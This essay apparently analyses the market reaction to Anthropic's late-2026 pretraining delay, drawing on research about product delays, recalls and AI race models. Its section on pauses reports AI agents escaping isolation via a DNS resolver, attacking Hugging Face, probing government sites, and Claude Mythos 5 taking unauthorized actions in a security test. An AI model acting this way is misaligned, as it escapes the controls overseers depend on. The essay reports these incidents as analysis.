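The delay's effect on revenue is less obvious for the whole of 2027, because Anthropic is growing so fast. Chittum cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that revenue will rise from about $52 billion in 2026 to $136 billion in 2027. If all of that growth came six weeks later, 2027 revenue would be about 10%, or $14 billion, lower.

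The pretraining delay should cost much less than that, since sales of existing models can keep growing in the meantime. If the next model would have gone on sale in mid-2027 and raised customers' spending by a quarter, six weeks without it would cost about $4 billion, or 3% of the year's revenue. That is similar in size to the difference between two optimistic forecasts, since Needham's growth forecast of 156%, applied to the same 2026 figure, gives about $3 billion less than Goldman's forecast.

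Eadicicco reported an open-ended pause on general releases, which is a bigger problem for Arounian's forecast. If his warning about extended delays covers releases as well as training, the condition on his forecast matters more than it first seems.

Arounian's claim that investors expected short delays has decent support. Anthropic had disclosed one pretraining delay in its prospectus and, in September, a pause in some other training. But his first note, as reported, didn't appear to allow for delays, so it's hard to check whether he had expected one. An analyst who recommended a stock a week earlier also has a reason to describe bad news as already expected. Even if he was right, those expectations would explain only why the shares didn't fall.

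### Was it too small to matter?

None of the people quoted dismissed the delay outright, although Arounian came close. The market report *Aufgrund von Sicherheitsbedenken verschiebt Anthropic den Start des Vortrainings* (2026) says that people hoping for faster progress from Anthropic's models might be a little disappointed, and its headline notes renewed enthusiasm for the shares.

Amodei disagreed, citing how close the race is. *EEUU.- Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (Europa Press, 2026) translates a passage in which he adds that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But he also described the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, which makes them easier for shareholders to ignore.

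A six-week delay can erase much of a company's technical lead but have little effect on its value, which depends on decades of profits. Amodei was talking about the race, and he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Analysts who had just recommended the shares had a reason to make it sound small.

### Does caution attract customers?

Europa Press attributes the rise to Amodei's call for safety, which it describes as Anthropic's hallmark. Its evidence is that the shares rose as much as 12% after the market opened, around the time he published the essay. It quotes no investor, and the technology rebound or the encryption rumor could also explain the timing.

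Amodei came closest to arguing that caution is good for business. He has long described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top," and in the essay he says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to encourage them at other companies. For that to work, enough customers, employees or investors must prefer a careful company. He described this as an aim and did not claim that the delay had won Anthropic any business.

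The analysts did see business customers as Anthropic's great strength, but for other reasons. Oliver mentioned adoption of new models that top the leaderboards, and Berg mentioned demand for AI coding agents. If businesses choose Claude mainly because it performs best, a delay puts that advantage at risk. Some customers may well value security too, especially those that give Claude access to confidential data, but none of the analysts quoted said the delay would help win them.

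### Does it show confidence in Anthropic's lead?

None of the analysts quoted described the delay as a sign that Anthropic was far enough ahead of its competitors to wait. Investors could have seen it that way, which would be a natural explanation for a rise. Oliver based his advice to "own the leader" on the company's products, and he is not quoted on what the delay showed about its lead.

Amodei also described the race as close, which counts against this reading because six weeks would be a large part of any lead Anthropic has. Investors might still have thought he was understating that lead, especially after a weekend of rumors about an encryption breakthrough.

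### Would the proposed rules help Anthropic?

MarketWatch writes that the shares closed above $100 for the first time after Amodei outlined a framework for AI regulation and ahead of an expected cybersecurity announcement. It mentions the delay in the next sentence. It does not explain why shareholders would welcome the framework, and it quotes no one who says they did.

Such a case is possible. A company worth more than $1 trillion can pay for audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a small competitor can, and a company that delays its own training is more credible when it asks Congress to restrain everyone. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and Anthropic would be among the first to reach those thresholds because its models are among the most capable.

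A week before the essay, Cramer warned shareholders in *Anthropic-Aktie nach holprigem Start* (2026) of a political bill still to come. That is some evidence against assuming that investors welcomed a proposal for new laws.

### Was it a warning about the models?

Nolan mentions the encryption rumors in the same paragraph as Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay. She reports that the rumors caused alarm about internet security, but that some experts thought the claims were probably overblown. She does not suggest that a discovery caused the delay.

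Another passage in the essay could have worried shareholders more than the delay. Europa Press reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei acknowledged that the number might seem high but said it was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

The other passage is about stopping altogether. In lines quoted by the Associated Press, Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Stopping would destroy much of the company's value. If investors saw a 1% chance of that and expected to lose three quarters of their money if it happened, the expected loss would be 0.75%, more than half of what the standard formula gives for a six-week delay. No analyst quoted in the press discussed this passage. They may have doubted that Anthropic would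 ever stop, or thought that the price already reflected the chance.

### Why the analysts' views are weak evidence

The analysts who probably knew Anthropic best, those at the banks that sold its new shares, had not yet published anything. Such banks usually wait some weeks before publishing research on a company, because they have a reason to praise what they have just sold. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, generally requires them to wait at least ten days. Most wait 25 days by custom, which in this case would run until mid-December. Wedbush, Canaccord and Oppenheimer published within a week of the listing, so they were presumably not among the banks that sold the shares.

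Analysts elsewhere also tend to give favorable ratings. Their firms may hope to take part in Anthropic's later fundraising, and the analysts want access to its managers. MarketWatch, citing the data company FactSet, counted at least a dozen buy ratings, three neutral ones and no sells. The lack of sells is weak evidence about Anthropic, because only about one rating in 20 across large American companies is a sell. At that rate, 15 independent ratings would include no sells 46% of the time.

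Price targets also go out of date quickly for a stock this volatile. Ives's year-end forecast was $120, and the shares closed above that on December 3, three sessions after his note. An analyst whose target has been passed has to raise it or stop recommending the stock, and raising it is usually easier. Moadel said on December 2 that insider sales and the end of lockup agreements could decide whether the shares stayed above $100. Both affect how many shares reach the market, regardless of when Anthropic trains its next model.

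Journalists' explanations need at least as much caution. Journalists have to explain a price move within hours, and the easiest way is to attribute it to something else that happened that day. One headline on Nolan's story said the shares jumped "on the news" of the delay, but the story's only evidence for this is the order of events.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Gains 5.9% as NVIDIA's Israel AI Factory Deal Lifts Partners* (2026) instead attributed part of the same rise to an Nvidia press release about AI infrastructure in Israel, time-stamped noon in New York. Anthropic had gained 5.9% since the open by 1:20 p.m., but the midday price reported by the Associated Press implies that about three quarters of that gain had come by around the time Nvidia published the release. Nvidia's own shares were up only 2.4%.

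## How markets have treated delays and safety measures elsewhere

Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay, but shares usually fall when a company delays a product. Economists have measured such falls in several hundred cases. They have also studied product recalls, in which a company sometimes pays for safety voluntarily, with less consistent results. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer of 2026, but neither was publicly traded at the time, so the market's response is harder to observe.

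### The cost of a late product

*Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) studied 101 companies that announced between 1984 and 1991 that they would miss a promised date for a new product. Their abnormal stock returns averaged −5.25% over the day before the announcement and the day itself, a loss of $119.3 million per company in 1991 dollars.

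An average over 101 companies is much more precise than one company's return. If a typical share moves by 4% over two days for unrelated reasons, the average of 101 such shares moves by only about 0.4%, because most of the unrelated news cancels out. An average loss of 5.25% is then far too large to be chance.

The loss was larger for companies that were smaller, sold fewer kinds of products or were in more competitive industries. Customers in a competitive industry can easily buy from someone else, and a company with many products depends less on any one of them. Hendricks and Singhal also argued that new customers in a fast-growing market are unlikely to wait. Anthropic's large size should limit its losses, but it otherwise resembles the companies that should lose most, because it sells one family of models in a fast-growing market against strong competitors.

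Chen, Chung and colleagues (2007), in *Intra-Industry Effects of Delayed New Product Introductions*, found an average loss of 11.40% over the same two-day window in 324 announcements from 1989 to 1997. They suggest that newer products were more valuable, so delaying them did more damage. But the median loss was only 4.06%, so a minority of very large losses pulled the average down. More than a quarter of the announcements came from drug makers, for which a delay can mean that regulators have doubts about the drug. Centocor's shares fell 41% in one day in 1992 after the Food and Drug Administration told the company there was not enough data to approve its main product.

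About 79% of the companies in that sample had negative abnormal returns, so a rise on the day of a delay is not very unusual, even for an ordinary late product. Some of the rises in the sample probably had nothing to do with the delay, since 68 of the 324 announcements coincided with other news from the same company.

Chen and colleagues focused mainly on competitors. A delay can help them by sending them customers, as when Advanced Micro Devices postponed a chip in 1995 and Intel's shares rose about 3%. It can also hurt them if investors suspect that the whole industry has the same problem. Competitors lost 0.28% on average, so the harm slightly outweighed the benefit. A security delay at one AI company could affect its rivals either way, because they need to protect their models from the same attackers. Alphabet's gain on November 30 doesn't show which effect was stronger, since the Jefferies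 ranking could explain it.

In *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance*, Hendricks and Singhal later found that profits also fell, with return on assets declining by a median of 2.7% to 3.4% over three years in a sample of 450 companies. Georgia Tech's summary of the research, *Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches*, puts the average loss of shareholder value at about 12% and quotes the researchers as calling the market's reaction "quite rational." Singhal adds that delays reduced profits regardless of when in a product's development they occurred, which is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's delay is harmless just because pretraining comes early.

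### Why the losses are so large

Receiving money later explains little of these losses. At a 12% discount rate, a company's value falls by 5.25% if all its cash flows arrive 5.4 months late, and by 11.40% if they arrive about a year late. Among the 73 announcements in Chen and colleagues' sample that gave a length, the median delay was three months, and most delays presumably affected only part of the company's sales.

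The losses also look large compared with the usual gain from announcing a new product. *New Product Development Announcements and Shareholder Value* (Eslami, Eshghi and Sadeh, 2025) combined 59 studies covering 56,262 announcements and found an average abnormal return of 1.212%. The average loss in the delay studies is at least four times that gain, even though postponing a product should cost less than the whole product is worth.

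Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of news. Investors often expect a new product before its maker announces it, so the price moves little on the day. Chen and colleagues also found their cases in newspapers, which are more likely to report a delay if the product is important. But investors probably also infer that a company that misses its own deadline may have an engineering problem, weak managers or more bad news to come. Georgia Tech lists poor management, lack of coordination and shortages of resources among the usual causes of delays.

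On this account, Anthropic's delay would be less damaging if investors believed Amodei's explanation. He presented the delay as a choice about how much protection a model should have, which a well-run company could make. But he also said that Anthropic's defenses did not yet meet the standard it wanted, and a skeptical shareholder could reasonably have asked why.

### When early action looks like bad news

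In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) examined recalls involving the US Consumer Product Safety Commission from 1996 to 2007. Their event study found that companies that had acted proactively lost more value than those that had responded more passively to complaints, whatever the type of company or product. Chen, Ganesan and Liu suggest that investors took swift action as a sign that the problem was too serious to leave alone.

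Investors can draw this conclusion because managers know more about the defect than investors do. Suppose 100 companies each discover a defect, and 20 of the defects are severe and 80 are mild. A mild defect costs 1% of a company's value. A severe one costs 10% if the company waits, but 6% if it recalls the product early. Managers know which kind they have, and those with severe defects are more likely to act early.

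| Choice | Severe defects | Mild defects | Chance that the defect is severe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall early | 16 | 16 | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wait | 4 | 64 | 6% | 1.5% |

Investors see only whether a company recalled early. If they judge the odds correctly, the shares of companies that recalled early fall by 3.5%, more than twice as much as the shares of other companies. Yet recalling early saves every company with a severe defect 4% of its value. A manager who compared only the two share price reactions would wrongly conclude that waiting is better.

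Recalling early stops being a bad signal if companies do it regardless of what they know. If all 100 did, investors would learn nothing from the timing, and each company's shares would fall by 2%. A company with an established policy of caution can come close to this, because investors can attribute its early action to the policy. The same action by a company that had always resisted caution would alarm them.

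Anthropic had some of this protection, because its prospectus and Amodei's September essay had prepared investors for caution. They could therefore have treated the delay as normal for the company, although they could not independently check whether Anthropic had found something worrying.

Investors may also read an AI company's safety warning as good news about its product, because a model that needs stronger protection may be unusually capable, and customers pay for capability. Traders who had heard the encryption rumor may have done so on November 30. Product recalls rarely have this effect, since recalling a car for faulty brakes gives nobody a new reason to buy it.

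Other research on recalls does not always match Chen, Ganesan and Liu's findings. Chinese companies have lost more when they were passive, and in some other samples the choice of strategy made no clear difference. Investors' views of early action may depend on the country, the industry and how serious the defect is.

Acting early also looks better over the long term. According to Texas A&M (2017), Liu, Shankar and Yun studied car recalls from 2005 to 2015 and found that recalls did lasting damage to companies' value. Voluntary recalls and efforts to put things right afterward, however, improved long-term returns, though they reduced short-term returns. MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, which gives the sample as 280 recalls, concludes that companies should "do the right thing" in such a crisis.

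This long-term result suggests that investors were wrong at first. In the example above, the companies that recalled early immediately lose 3.5%. If investors judged the odds correctly, those companies' shares shouldn't drift on average afterward, because recoveries at companies with mild defects would offset further falls at those with severe ones once the facts come out. A lasting advantage for voluntary recalls means that investors underestimated the benefits of acting early, unless the companies that did so were also better run in other ways. Long-term returns are harder to interpret than two-day returns because more unrelated news affects them.

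*Do initial stock price reactions provide a good measurement stick for marketing strategies?* compares the market's immediate reactions to new product announcements with how the products later sold. Investors misjudged products more often than one would expect in a highly efficient market. So even a precise measurement of investors' first-day reaction to Anthropic's delay would show only what they thought it would cost, and they could easily have been wrong.

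### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI explained its first slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On August 10, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had said the Astra delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity.

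The new safeguards will keep costing OpenAI money after the pause. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. It also said that meeting its higher security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." An investor valuing OpenAI might reasonably care more about these continuing costs than about two lost weeks.

Just before OpenAI's statement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own training pause, which had lasted several weeks, according to Nolan. In one of the two incidents that led to the pause, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model had kept believing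 it was in a simulation even after finding evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

OpenAI then paused again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that on September 20 an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. OpenAI announced on September 25 that it was pausing training of its most advanced models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. It expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

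| Company | Date disclosed | What it paused or delayed | Length given at the time | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Open-ended | More evidence of alignment and tests of safeguards |
| Anthropic | Around September 1 | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
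| OpenAI | September 25 | Training of its most advanced models | Open-ended | The agent's escape on September 20 |
| Anthropic | November 30 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Precaution |

In the summer and September cases, the controls around OpenAI's agents failed, but the agents themselves were, if anything, too resourceful. Late products often have a different problem, which is that they don't work yet. Georgia Tech says that Microsoft lost 10% of its expected sales in the second half of 2006 because Windows Vista and Office 2007 were not ready. A shareholder might worry less about a pause caused by failed controls than about a model that didn't work, but more about lawsuits and new laws.

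Even if OpenAI had been listed, its share price would not have clearly shown what investors thought of its pauses. Each came with news of rogue agents, which would probably have lowered the price anyway. OpenAI also did not fully explain its two-week summer pause until it was over. Investors' reaction to Anthropic's November 30 announcement is easier to interpret in one respect, because the announcement did not come with news of an incident behind the delay.

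### SoftBank's fall in September

The clearest sign that investors dislike slowdowns was the fall in shares of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that owns about 13% of OpenAI. They fell 11.2% on Monday, September 14 (Chan, 2026, *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge after calls*). Over the weekend, Sam Altman had backed Amodei's call for the AI industry to slow down for safety. Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) also linked the fall to those calls.

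The overall market explains little of SoftBank's fall. Japan's Nikkei 225 index fell only 0.8% that day. Even assuming SoftBank normally moves twice as much as the index, its abnormal return was −9.6%. Shares of some AI suppliers also fell sharply, including the memory makers Kioxia (6%) and SK Hynix (5.3%). These companies would sell fewer chips if AI companies trained fewer or smaller models, so their declines fit the same explanation.

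But there was other bad news for SoftBank. In an interview published that Saturday, Altman had also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, so SoftBank would have to wait longer for a market price for its stake and an easy way to sell some of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, puts the day's largest fall at 13% and relays a Bloomberg report that SoftBank had arranged a larger loan for its OpenAI investment than it first sought. More debt makes a company's shares more sensitive to changes in the value of its assets.

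If the slowdown alone caused SoftBank's 11.2% fall, and OpenAI made up half of the value of SoftBank's shares, OpenAI would have had to lose about 22% of its value. Under the standard discounting formula, a loss that large would require all of OpenAI's cash to arrive about two years late. Investors may have feared something like that, or lasting restrictions on AI, but it seems more likely that the canceled listing and the debt added to the fall.

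SoftBank's shares are also very volatile and can fall by 10% or more without news of a slowdown. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off* (2026) reports that they fell by as much as 16.58% on November 20 during a general decline in technology stocks.

Investors on September 14 also feared something different from what Anthropic's shareholders faced in November. Dan Baker of the research firm Morningstar told Chan that SoftBank's fall probably reflected the possibility that regulators would slow AI development. He thought investors might also expect further losses of control to slow it. Either kind of slowdown would affect the whole industry for an unknown length of time. Anthropic's delay was its own, had an approximate length, and would end at a time the company had a say in.

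That difference could make investors more afraid of an industry-wide slowdown than of one company's delay, even though an industry-wide slowdown would not put the company behind its rivals. Slower progress everywhere would postpone the huge future revenue on which AI companies' valuations depend, while a six-week delay at one company would affect that revenue much less. But Amodei asked again on November 30 for laws that could slow the whole industry, and AI suppliers' shares rose that day. Either investors did not expect Congress to act on his proposals, or the technology rebound outweighed their concern.

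### Where Anthropic's delay does not fit

Anthropic's delay would not have qualified for Chen and colleagues' sample. They needed trading data from 200 to 60 days before each announcement, and Anthropic was not yet listed then. They also included only the initial announcement of each delay. If Anthropic's October prospectus described the same pretraining delay, the prospectus was the initial announcement, and investors would have allowed for most of the cost in the offer price, so that part would not appear in daily returns.

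Anthropic also did not miss a promised date, since Amodei had not announced when the next Claude model would be released. The companies in Hendricks and Singhal's sample had told customers when to expect a product, and some customers had presumably planned around that date. Investors surely had their own expectations for Claude, but missing those hurts a company's reputation less than breaking a public promise.

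Amodei's rough estimate of the delay's length may also have helped. Hendricks and Singhal found some evidence that companies lose less when they say how long a delay will last, since customers are less likely to give up on the product. Six weeks is half the median delay in Chen and colleagues' sample, but it was only a minimum, and the separate pause on general releases had no stated end.

These differences all suggest a smaller loss than the 5.25% average for late products. The share price is consistent with that, since if the delay had caused a 5.25% loss, other factors would have had to lift the shares by about 22% in one session.

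## Whether competition punishes a company that slows down

Many people in AI believe a company that slows down alone will lose to faster rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and wanted governments or rivals to help slow everyone down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries that week: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

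Anthropic's rise on November 30 seems to be weak evidence against this belief. Investors who expected the company to fall behind should have sold, but most of the damage rivals could do would take months or years to appear.

### What a slower company could lose

The most obvious loss for a company that slows down is customers. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the two companies' pledges to slow down worried some of their startup customers before either company went public. A startup that builds its product on Claude may be counting on next year's model to be better. Since both companies were promising to slow down, its alternatives were Google or an open-weight model. Safety measures also cost money that customers may not pay. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI said it would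 not bill customers for the extra computing its new monitoring needs.

Researchers may also leave a slower company to work on more capable models elsewhere. But some of the best-known departures of 2026 suggest that a company can also lose staff by going too fast. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he thought that it and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly toward self-improving AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him but stayed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists resignations among the reasons OpenAI became more cautious. Nolan reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary.

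Investors may be less willing to fund a company that is already behind. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Some shareholders were disappointed that the company was not catching up with Anthropic. In September OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing because of concerns about AI safety. Curry thought this might give Anthropic more room for its own listing (*OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*, 2026). Anthropic went on to raise about $94 billion, so it could afford a delay better than OpenAI could.

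A frontier AI company's lead can also grow by itself, because companies use their best models to build the next ones. If a better model lets the leading company do research 10% faster, a six-week lead grows by about five weeks in a year. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

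### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

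A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it expects to gain ε × se/μ. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

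s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises with μ, because a high μ means winning depends more on skill than on taking risks.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, a larger lead over the second team, Δ, lets the leader be more careful. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to compete if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1.

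The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with a μ of 2 and an e of 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would cut the 60% risk to 20%. Knowing rivals' capability makes the race more dangerous here, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks. When enmity is low, however, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

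The race in this model has one winner and then ends. Real AI companies have so far sold one AI system after another, and a company in second place can still earn billions. The model therefore fits a race to build self-improving AI more closely than ordinary competition over the next version of Claude. Its teams also take into account all the harm a disaster would cause, whereas a company's shareholders would bear only part of it.

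### When a rival's response decides the result

A simpler example shows how much depends on what the other company does. Suppose companies A and B compete for customers worth 100 in profit. If they move at the same pace, each gets 50. If only one waits, it gets 40 and the other gets 60. A company that keeps going also loses 4 on average to thefts and accidents that waiting would have prevented.

| | B keeps going | B waits |
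|---|---|---|
| A keeps going | A 46, B 46 | A 56, B 40 |
| A waits | A 40, B 56 | A 50, B 50 |

If B will keep going whatever happens, A gets 46 by keeping going and 40 by waiting, so it loses 6 by slowing down alone. If B will copy whatever A does, A gets 46 by keeping going and 50 by waiting, so it gains 4 by slowing down. Waiting is therefore better for A on average if the chance that B will copy it is above 60%.

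But B has a reason not to follow. If A waits, B gets 56 by continuing and 50 by waiting too. B may still wait if the two companies will face the same choice again. If A would never wait again after being left behind, B would gain 6 now by continuing but lose 4 in each later round, so it would be worse off overall after two later rounds. A's threat doesn't work if one round could settle the race permanently, or if B can't tell whether A waited. A law that made both companies wait would remove the problem.

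### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

Amodei agrees that commercial competition pushes companies toward less safety, a race to the bottom he calls "very real." But he argues in the November essay that a careful company can create pressure in the other direction. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

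In the two-company example, this pressure would reduce what B gets from continuing while A waits. If B lost recruits and customers worth another 7, it would get 49 instead of 56, which is less than it would get by waiting.

Amodei does not think example and reputation are enough, so he also wants binding rules. He admits that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

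There is some evidence that companies copy one another's safety practices.

| Measure | First company | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing some reinforcement learning | OpenAI, disclosed August 18 | Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks later |
| Giving outside evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic, September | OpenAI promised the same by September 12 |
| Publishing how well pretrained models predict text | OpenAI, late November | Anthropic did the same on December 4 |
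| Delaying pretraining | Anthropic, November 30 | No matching delay reported by December 4 |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model in capabilities research | Anthropic, November 30 | No matching wait reported by December 4 |

The promise about evaluators is the clearest case of one company following another. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman calling Amodei's commitment "a great idea" and saying that OpenAI would do the same. The pauses are weaker evidence, because both companies were responding to dangerous incidents in July and Anthropic may have stopped training before it knew of OpenAI's decision. Good practice has also spread from OpenAI to Anthropic. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic acknowledges, in a footnote to the November essay, that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer.

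Rivals have not matched the two measures most likely to make a company fall behind. Five days is too short a time to conclude that none will, but rivals quickly copied the measures that carried less competitive risk.

### How rivals answered the delay

OpenAI does not seem to have delayed anything in response. In the November 30 OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on those limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Constantin and Lotz report only one pause by OpenAI, in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment. OpenAI says that pause came "at a real competitive cost."

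If that is the "similar step" Deutscher described, OpenAI slowed down two months before Anthropic announced its delay, and for a different reason. A shareholder who thought on November 30 that OpenAI had just matched the delay was probably mistaken.

OpenAI's proposal would make future delays easier to match, but it doesn't explain how companies would be made to comply. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals as early as September, and Siddiqui expected agreement to be difficult. Altman also said that month that focusing on safety would have a downside but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

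Anthropic's chief science officer next published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The December 4 publication was a reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's record in late November. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this exchange could make the race more dangerous by showing each company how close the other is. But that result assumes the companies make no agreement. Companies that want common limits need to measure one another's progress, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

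Press reports mention no matching delay at Google, Meta or SpaceX. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says Elon Musk had responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, but praising a proposal does not commit him to a delay. Customers could still switch to these three companies if both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed. 凤凰网 reported that one user replied to Amodei's announcement by hoping that Google would crush them.

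### Does the share price favor either view?

A rise in Anthropic's shares would support the Race to the Top only if investors bought because they expected caution to attract customers and recruits, as Amodei's argument implies. The shares could also have risen because investors expected OpenAI to match the delay, or because they thought the delay too small to matter and were buying for other reasons.

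The timing rules out part of the second explanation. Anthropic's stock opened 5.2% higher before OpenAI published its post, so the opening gain could not have been a reaction to the post, though investors may have guessed that OpenAI would follow.

The rise is also weak evidence against a race to the bottom. A company that continues while its rival waits can gain customers over several product releases, even if the rival's shares rise on the first day. Managers also respond to more than their own share price. Google might still have gained by continuing even if investors had rewarded Anthropic for its caution.

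However, Anthropic's share price could affect the race by changing what executives believe. If the heads of other AI companies conclude that shareholders tolerate delays, they may be more willing to delay their own models. Each company would then have more reason to expect its rivals to match a delay. This could happen even if the executives misread why Anthropic's shares rose.

### Critics who want more than a short delay

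The AI Futures Project called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but too small. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

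On this view, the November delay barely matters by itself, since the group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Lifland sees more promise in the waiting periods. But the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to require would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, so the group wants a longer wait. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made a similar point about OpenAI in August, telling Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause."

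Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind the delay. Anthropic sets an example by staying at the frontier, which encourages rivals to copy its safety practices but also to build more capable models faster. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate." He also points out that Amodei admits a company can lead by example from second place, though Amodei says it would do so less effectively.

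RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gave a different defense. Suppose Anthropic believes things will go well with a probability of about 80% if it builds the most advanced AI first, and 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make the world less safe, and the sensible policy is to keep competing while asking everyone to slow down.

This holds only if Anthropic's withdrawal would leave its rivals as careless as before. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race with fewer competitors is often safer. With a μ of 2, an e of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, going from three teams to two cuts the risk from 33% to zero. If Anthropic's withdrawal raised its rivals' chance of success from 60% to above 80%, withdrawing would be the better choice. Mowshowitz and RogerDearnaley disagree partly about how much of the race Anthropic causes.

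Dave Karpf objects to letting AI companies set the pace at all, though he was responding to the September essay, not the November delay. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals favor Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient.

Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators, who would work alongside Anthropic's employees. Someone would have to pay them. They would not be independent if Anthropic's investors paid them well, and if they earned a fifth of what their colleagues did, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Amodei compared them to supervisors inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose large fines.

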